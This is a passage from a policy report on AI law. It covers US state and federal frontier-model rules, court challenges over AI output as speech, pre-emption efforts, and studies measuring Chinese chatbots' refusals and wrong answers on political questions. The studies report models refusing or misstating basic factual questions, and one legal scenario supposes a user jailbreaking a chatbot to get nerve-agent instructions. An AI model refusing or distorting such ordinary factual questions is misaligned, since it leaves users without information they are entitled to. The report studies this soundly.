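The act still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must disclose their owners. The act also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent office, so it relies on developers to decide how detailed their frameworks should be. New York's office could eventually require more detail, and a developer would probably publish one framework that satisfied both states.

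### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination, and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI used for important decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers (companies that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

That duty concerned results, but a company could meet it largely through paperwork. The act presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it maintained a risk-management programme, assessed each system's impact at least once a year and gave consumers the required notices. Developers earned the same presumption mainly by documenting their systems and the known risks. The Attorney General could rebut the presumption with evidence that the company had been careless. The penalty was up to $20,000 per violation, and private individuals could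 not sue.

For example, suppose a lender's software rejected qualified Black applicants twice as often as qualified white ones. The disparity alone would not have proved a breach. The lender would have had a strong defence if it had assessed the software properly and looked for such disparities, and a weak one if it had never checked. But by checking, the lender would also have learned of the disparity, and it could hardly have claimed to be taking reasonable care if it then did nothing.

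The act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and after opponents sued, the Attorney General said he would not enforce it that summer. The act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026).

The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision. Goodwin reports that it removes the requirement for impact assessments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies must instead tell consumers about the technology, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review. The new law also covers some federally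 regulated businesses that the old one exempted.

This version is easier for consumers to check. A rejected applicant knows whether an explanation arrived, but could never have known whether a bank had done an adequate impact assessment. But it is worse at finding discrimination. A letter that cites a short credit history may be accurate even if the software treats one group unfairly. Only a comparison across thousands of applicants would show that unfairness, and the new law no longer requires anyone to make one.

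### Proposals for mandatory audits

California moved towards outside checks on AI in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. These laws help create a market for audits, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to buy them.

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to audit their compliance with its transparency rules. It would also have protected whistleblowers and restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

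On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
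| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending tests resemble the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, though the bill still uses computing power to decide who is covered at all. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those developers.

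In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer pays for the audit. The audit would reveal that a developer had skipped a promised test, which under SB 53 might be discovered only through a leak, but not that the framework's commitments were too weak.

The verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough, which partly answers ARI's complaint that no law requires them to be. To meet the bill's standard, safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

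That standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits a year and had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill would let officials set minimum requirements for assessments, and they might require a more cautious approach.

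Verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give verifiers a reason to report problems in writing, which should partly offset the temptation to please a paying client.

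A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for renewable periods of 90 days on a full one. The maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation per day for breaking such an order and $1 million per violation per day for most other breaches. At the lower rate, the penalty for a breach that lasted a month could be about 30 times California's maximum.

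The bill also widens the definition of a critical safety incident by dropping SB 53's injury requirement, so a theft of model weights or a loss of control would be reportable even if it hurt nobody. But the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections and would block states from imposing new obligations in the same field.

OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill has made little visible progress. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to consider it and for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills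 Cleared Committee this Summer*. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included external auditors.

Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it still unclear what kind of AI legislation the party would pursue.

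### One dangerous answer under each law

Suppose in February 2027 a chemistry graduate jailbreaks a chatbot and gets expert-level instructions for making a nerve agent. The instructions are correct and not publicly available. The developer has $20 billion in revenue, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it in both the United States and the EU. The table shows how the legal result depends on the surrounding facts. It treats the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it.

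| What else happened | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework, and nobody was hurt | No breach and no duty to report | No breach if the safeguards were adequate, which the Commission can investigate | No breach of the framework, but the verifier could find the safeguards inadequate |
| The framework promised a test of the safeguards, and the developer skipped it | Breach, up to $1 million | Evidence that the developer failed to assess and mitigate the risk; a fine of up to $600 million | Breach, up to $1 million a day |
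| Somebody used the instructions to kill 60 people | Report due within 15 days; the deaths themselves are not a breach | Report due within ten days under the code, and a likely investigation | Report due, and a possible order to suspend the model |

SB 53 would also apply if the developer had announced that its model could not give such help when its own tests showed that it could. The announcement would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if no user ever obtained the instructions. The duty to report would be less clear if the attack killed ten people instead of 60. The act refers to harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a court would have to decide whether that covers an attack that could have killed more than 50 people but did not.

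New York's law would have much the same results as California's, but with a shorter reporting deadline and a higher maximum penalty for repeat offenders. Neither of Colorado's laws would apply, because the chatbot made no decision about anybody's job, loan or home. Under China's Interim Measures, by contrast, if officials considered the instructions illegal content, the provider would have to correct the problem and report it, even if nobody was hurt and the provider had followed every step of its safety plan.

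The victims' families could not sue under SB 53, but the act leaves their other legal rights intact. They could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions the company had considered necessary.

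## Court rulings and federal efforts to displace state laws

AI companies and their users have challenged output mandates and process mandates in American courts. They rely mostly on the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech, and on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Judges decided several cases on timing or on who had the right to sue, so they have said little about how far a state can regulate a model's output. The Trump administration and members of Congress have meanwhile tried to override many of the state laws.

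### How courts judge laws about speech

A law is *content-based* if it singles out speech for its subject or message. A ban on deceptive videos of candidates is content-based, while a limit on the volume of loudspeakers is *content-neutral*. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based laws, and few pass, because the state must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law has to meet only *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires it to advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

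The First Amendment does not protect certain kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity. But it can protect false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. A state therefore cannot justify a ban on deepfakes only by showing that they are fake.

Courts are more lenient with laws that keep sexual material from children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. A ban on chatbots showing minors sexually explicit images is therefore fairly likely to survive a court challenge. No equally clear precedent supports Washington's restrictions on chatbots discouraging users from taking breaks or encouraging gifts.

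Forcing someone to speak also interferes with speech, and courts often apply strict scrutiny to it. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply this looser test to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell women about state-funded abortions, because the centres did not provide those services and abortion is a controversial subject.

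A notice that a chatbot is not human is short and factual, and it describes the company's own product, so it should pass the looser test easily. SB 243 also requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That warning is easier to challenge in court because a company can dispute it.

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. It does not protect a company from liability for material the company helped to create. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its operator will struggle to argue that they are somebody else's information. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, using the example of an AI that writes poetry. A company could reply that the user supplied the prompt, which is a better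 argument when a chatbot translates a user's letter than when it gives advice.

A plaintiff also needs *standing*, which means a real injury that the law causes and a court can remedy. Someone who sues before the state has enforced a law must show a credible threat of enforcement against them. A company normally cannot assert its users' rights. Courts make an exception for *overbreadth* claims, in which a challenger argues that a law restricts too much protected speech by other people. To win, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

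### Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. The best argument for protection rests on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who received the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign writers had First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, a state that forbids a chatbot to discuss a subject restricts what people can read, even if neither the model nor its developer counts as a speaker.

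Developers can also claim the output as their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. A developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to avoid taking sides on abortion. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) also cites a 2011 ruling that gave video games full protection on the ground that the Constitution's protections do not vary when a new medium appears.

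The best argument against protection is that no person chose the words. Unlike an editor, who reads an article before printing it, a developer doesn't read a chatbot's answer before the user does, and often can't predict it. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI to decide which posts are hateful. Courts have also refused to protect some software because of what it does. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites a 2026 appeals ruling that computer code for printing guns was not expressive. On this view, an image generator is a tool that a state can regulate like any other dangerous product.

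Two trial judges have accepted versions of this argument. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

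The other ruling concerned California's SB 976, which restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. Meta, TikTok and Google asked a court to suspend those provisions, and Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He held that the systems that rank posts carry no expressive message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors' feeds are not protected*.

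Companies had hoped that if they lost Section 230's protection for a feature because it was their own work, the First Amendment would protect it as their speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that after Davila's order, a company could lose both of its main defences at once. Chatbot developers could also lose both.

The ruling on feeds is hard to apply to chatbot answers. Few readers would take the order of other people's posts in a feed as a message, but the sentences in a chatbot's answer mean something to the reader whoever chose the words. The ruling is more useful to states that regulate design features, such as Oregon, which limits rewards that keep minors using a chatbot longer. When a law controls what adults can ask a chatbot about, the argument from readers' rights seems stronger than the argument that nobody is speaking.

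### The main cases

| Case | Law | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California AB 2655, election deepfakes on platforms | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230 |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California AB 2839, distributing election deepfakes (original version) | Struck down, August 2025 | First Amendment |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | Minnesota's election deepfake law | Injunction refused; appeals court agreed, February 2026 | Standing and delay |
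| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's nudification ban | Injunction refused, September 2026; appeals court suspended the ban on 2 October | Delay and no irreparable harm; the appeals court gave no reasons |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California AB 2013, training-data summaries | Injunction refused, March 2026 | xAI had not shown that it was likely to win |
| xAI's suit against Colorado | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Legislature replaced the act, May 2026 | Repeal |

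### Election deepfakes

Christopher Kohls, the parodist who challenged both of California's 2024 election laws, had made a fake campaign advertisement in Kamala Harris's voice. Elon Musk shared it on X, and X joined the case against AB 2655. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the challengers accused the state of pushing platforms to censor themselves. The state replied that the deepfakes were unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms".

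Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 without having to settle that argument. The act required platforms to remove or label material that their users had posted, and he held that Section 230 overrides such a law. In that ruling, he did not decide whether a state may ban the deepfakes themselves. The ruling also doesn't stop Congress from imposing the same duty, since Section 230 is a federal statute and Congress can make exceptions to it. Congress has already imposed a similar duty for intimate images in the Take It Down Act.

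AB 2839 applied to the people who distribute deepfakes, and Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own speech. Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. The act was content-based, because it singled out speech about candidates and elections, and the state had less restrictive ways to protect voters. It covered material that was merely likely to damage a candidate's reputation or prospects. It also required satirical videos to carry a label in type as large as any other text in the video. When Mendez first suspended the law in October 2024, he found that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

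Congress could not fix that defect by passing the same law, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. California narrowed the act in 2026, and it no longer requires a label on obvious satire. The act remains content-based, so it may still have to pass strict scrutiny.

Minnesota's election law has survived so far for reasons unrelated to its merits. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared deepfakes, challenged it. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in February 2026. Kohls lacked standing because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and his videos were labelled as parody. Franson had waited more than a year after the law passed to challenge it, which suggested that her need for protection was not urgent.

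A plaintiff with clear standing could therefore bring the same claim again. But they would have to say in court that they want to post realistic fakes of candidates without consent, and few people would do that. A criminal defendant could also raise the constitutional question if Minnesota ever prosecuted someone under the law.

### xAI's challenge to the nudification ban

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, days before the state's ban on nudification tools took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in a two-page *Order*, refused on 31 July. He pointed out that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that any harm was not immediate.

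xAI still wanted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while a case continues. A judge weighs four factors: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest. On 4 September Frank refused again. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide the First Amendment question and relied on the lack of irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

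xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI disputed the finding of delay and said that its image generator, Grok Imagine, had "rigorous protections" against such images. The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. The pause lasts while the appeal is pending. Appeals judges usually consider the chance of success before they suspend a law, so some of them may doubt this one, but a single unexplained sentence is weak evidence of how they will rule.

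The case matters beyond Minnesota because it tests whether a state can ban an AI capability. xAI argues that the ban is content-based and far too broad. The images it says the law would cover include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. The company also objects that the law has no exceptions for satire, journalism, medicine or consent, and that it penalises even companies that forbid nudification and enforce that rule. It says Minnesota could rely on existing laws against sharing intimate images.

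The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that xAI itself is not speaking. xAI's own complaint describes Grok's pictures as images that users create. The state also argues that xAI can't speak for those users, because the company prohibits them from nudifying real people and has sued some who did. Describing users as the creators fits awkwardly with xAI's position in Colorado, where it complained that the state was altering what Grok says and so treated the output as the company's own expression.

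Minnesota also argues that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates a feature of a tool, and someone can still legally make the same picture by hand in Photoshop. This is the weakest part of the state's case. The law defines forbidden results by what they depict, a realistic intimate part of an identifiable person, so a court could easily find it content-based. xAI could also argue that the ban does not really protect the victim if a skilled person can legally make the same picture. Minnesota responds that automatic tools are a different problem because they make the harm so quick and easy. It cites 2026 figures from xAI's complaint, including 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

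Those numbers help Minnesota against the overbreadth claim. The proper comparison is between the protected and unprotected images that the ban covers, so Grok's harmless landscapes and colouring pages are irrelevant. If nearly all the covered images are sexual and were made without the subjects' consent, a few satirical pictures of governors will not be enough to strike down the whole law.

Minnesota's own reading of the law helps xAI somewhat, though. The state confirms that the ban covers editing a picture of a fully clothed man to put him in a Speedo. It also says that someone who wants to satirize a politician as a shirtless strongman can use Photoshop. Elsewhere it argues that the law exempts parody because a reasonable viewer would not believe it. But a realistic picture of a shirtless politician could be both satirical and believable, so the exemption may not cover it.

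Earlier cases suggest that a narrower law would survive even strict scrutiny. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Unlike the nudification ban, that law contained several exemptions and required proof that the sharer knew or should have known that the person had not consented. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face on a sexual image of an adult. The court held that such an image was not automatically excluded from First Amendment protection, since no child had been abused to make it, but that the conviction survived strict scrutiny. Minnesota could therefore defend its ban most easily for images of children and of adults who did not consent.

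If xAI wins, the state could add exceptions for consent and satire, or penalise only companies that lack reasonable safeguards. The second change would make the ban more like a law on how developers manage risk.

### Process laws as speech laws

A company can raise a First Amendment objection even to a law that only requires it to write documents, because writing a document is speech.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a summary of each system's training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources and approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general laws on unfair business practices.

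xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, it argued that the act compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. xAI also claimed in its motion that the act violated due process.

On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the act. Unlike the Minnesota judge, he based his decision on the strength of the company's claims. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He was ruling only on the case as it stood at that stage (Brittain, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI could still win with evidence that a specific disclosure would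 reveal a specific secret. But to prove this, a company must describe the secret, at least to the judge, and explain why the high-level summary the law requires would reveal it.

The trade secret claim mainly threatens process mandates. A detailed account of training data or safety tests might reveal something a competitor could use, unlike a notice that a chatbot is not human. SB 53 reduces that risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

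Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how a reporting duty can fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ordered the suspension of a state law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges thought such reports forced companies to take positions on contested subjects, so the looser test for factual disclosures did not apply. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. It reasoned that the state was using the businesses as censors.

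These rulings threaten some AI process mandates more than others. A developer that reports whether its model can help make a nerve agent is describing the result of a technical test, not taking sides in a political dispute, and SB 53 lets it choose its own thresholds. A duty to assess whether a chatbot spreads misinformation or harms children's development would be much closer to the laws the Ninth Circuit rejected. Legislatures that want their process mandates to survive in court therefore have a reason to keep the required reports factual and to avoid making companies judge lawful speech.

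xAI's suit against Colorado treated the 2024 act's duty to prevent discrimination as an attack on Grok's speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. The claim seems weak for the decisions that the act mainly covered. A score that ranks job applicants is part of a hiring decision, and employment law has long prohibited discriminatory hiring even though employers communicate their decisions in words. The claim would be stronger if a state made a general chatbot change its answers to political questions.

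The courts did not draw that distinction because the legislature replaced the act before they could rule, and judges normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot. A company could challenge the notices and explanations required by the new law as compelled speech, but an accurate explanation of why a lender rejected someone is close to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow. xAI and the Justice Department lost the chance to win a precedent, though the repeal gave them much of what they had asked for.

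### The executive order against state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called *pre-emption*. Congress can expressly displace certain state laws by statute. Courts can also infer pre-emption if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A president cannot displace a state law by executive order alone.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, in particular those that make models alter "truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The description of altered outputs fits some output mandates and Colorado's duty on discrimination, while the one about disclosure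 is aimed at process mandates such as AB 2013.

States with "onerous" AI laws may also lose some federal money for broadband, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. This is the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. States could argue in court that Congress provided those funds for broadband and never made them depend on AI policy.

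Lawsuits by the Justice Department face the same difficulties as private ones. The government has to identify a constitutional provision or federal statute that a state law violates, and there is no general federal statute on AI safety. The order also suggests that some state laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

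In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations, including a single national standard that would displace state laws imposing "undue burdens" but leave states some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The executive order also asked the FTC to explain when a state law that changes a model's truthful outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC responded with a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that, under the proposal, companies risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Colorado had already replaced its act when the FTC issued the proposal.

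The proposal appears designed to make obeying a state law a violation of federal law. If companies could not obey both, courts might find the state law pre-empted. But a company could obey both by telling its users about the change, because it would then not be deceiving anyone. A policy statement is also not binding by itself, so the FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and prove that it misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

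Fentonmiller disputes the FTC's theory of deception. The FTC reasons that companies advertise their models as helpful, that consumers therefore expect the most accurate answers possible, and that any undisclosed shaping of the answers is deceptive. He objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. Such evidence matters because chatbot users may well expect developers to train their models to be tactful or to refuse some requests.

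Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not judge what is true. *Moody* supports them, because the Supreme Court said there that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance, and the same principle applies to a federal agency. The objection is much weaker where a company makes a specific false claim about its product. If a company advertised a model as free of political instructions but secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could act under its ordinary powers, because the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising.

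xAI's argument against Colorado would also be trouble for the FTC if courts accepted it. If a model's answers are the developer's protected speech, a federal agency can't freely correct their slant any more than a state can. If they are not protected, the FTC gains room to act, but so do the states whose laws the administration opposes.

The FTC took public comments on the statement over the summer. In early December 2026 it appears to be still only a proposal.

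### Bills that would displace state laws

Congress could displace state AI laws by statute. The most developed attempt began in June 2026 with a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated systems after their release.

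Even with that limit, the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

On its most natural reading, the draft would have affected process mandates most. SB 53 regulates how developers assess and control their models' risks, and AB 2013 concerns the data they train on. SB 243 would probably have survived because it applies to operators that offer chatbots to the public, and Minnesota's election law would probably have survived too. The First Amendment is a greater threat to the output mandates. Congress could therefore displace a state's process mandates while the courts strike down its output mandates.

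Some laws would be hard to classify as regulating either development or deployment. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. An operator can comply by writing system instructions for the chatbot, which are clearly part of deployment. If instructions failed and the company had to fine-tune the model, it might argue that the state was regulating development. A court would then have to decide whether the law's target or its practical effect on training mattered more. The California AI Transparency Act raises the same problem because it requires developers to build marks into what their systems generate.

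The FRONTIER Act followed in July and covers a narrower subject. Its sponsors want uniform rules on catastrophic risk so that developers don't face different requirements from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would replace the state rules with audits and assessments stricter than anything in SB 53. States would lose the power to set stricter rules of their own, but their residents could end up with more protection than state law now gives them.

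Senate negotiators were working on a broader deal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care would let courts judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which SB 53 does not do. Until Congress passes such a bill, neither the executive order nor the FTC's proposal excuses companies from obeying state laws in force.

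## Measurements of Chinese models under content rules

China's internet regulator does not publish models' test scores, so outsiders have to question chatbots to learn how its content rules affect their answers. Most have asked about politics and measured how often the models refuse to answer, give wrong answers or repeat the government's position.

### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Each question asked for basic information, such as who the dissident Liu Xiaobo was. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each model every question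 in 100 separate conversations, with fewer for Ernie Bot.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so these figures leave out long evasions.

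The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as the arrest of the journalist Gao Yu. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the GPT models' range. The automated accuracy check agreed with human judges in 83% of cases, so small differences between models mean little.

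Some wrong answers disputed the premise of the question. For example, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. In other cases, models made up facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

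The models tested are now old. Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in early 2025 and the others in 2023, all before China's current standard took effect in November 2025.

### Could something other than regulation explain the gap?

Chinese models might refuse more because of their training data. After decades of censorship, Chinese websites contain little about protests or dissidents, so a model trained on them may lack the information to answer. If training data were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should refuse far less in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They questioned Ernie Bot only in Chinese, so they could not make this comparison for it. The result weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because a model trained mostly on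 Chinese text might lack the same facts in both languages.

Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 of the 145 questions, which covered subjects that people in China can discuss or that the government itself publicises. These subjects, listed in a supplement, include the 1911 Revolution, the law against domestic violence and Xi Jinping. Pan and Xu used the 30 questions to check whether the overall gap might arise because Chinese developers have less money and computing power, or customers who want different things. In that case their models should do worse on harmless questions too. General technical weakness would not explain why BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and then on ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans.

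The release dates are also consistent with regulation contributing to refusals. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate, and one model is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause of the refusals, but they do not claim to have proved it. They compared finished models, whose developers differ in many ways besides the law they work under. Even if censorship did cause the refusals, older rules could be responsible rather than the Interim Measures, since Chinese internet companies had to censor political content long before 2023. Comparing versions of one model from before and after a rule change would give better evidence.

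### Where chat services block questions and answers

Pan and Xu questioned the models through programming interfaces, but most people use a website or an app, which may have extra filters. When Pan and Xu tried Ernie Bot's website by hand, some questions ended the conversation and erased it from the chat history.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied these filters in five chat services in March 2025 (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Software typed each question into each website five times. The researchers also recorded the data passing between the browser and the service, which let them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal written by the model.

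The table shows how many of the 80 questions in each language a service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 78% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 37% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 26% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6% |

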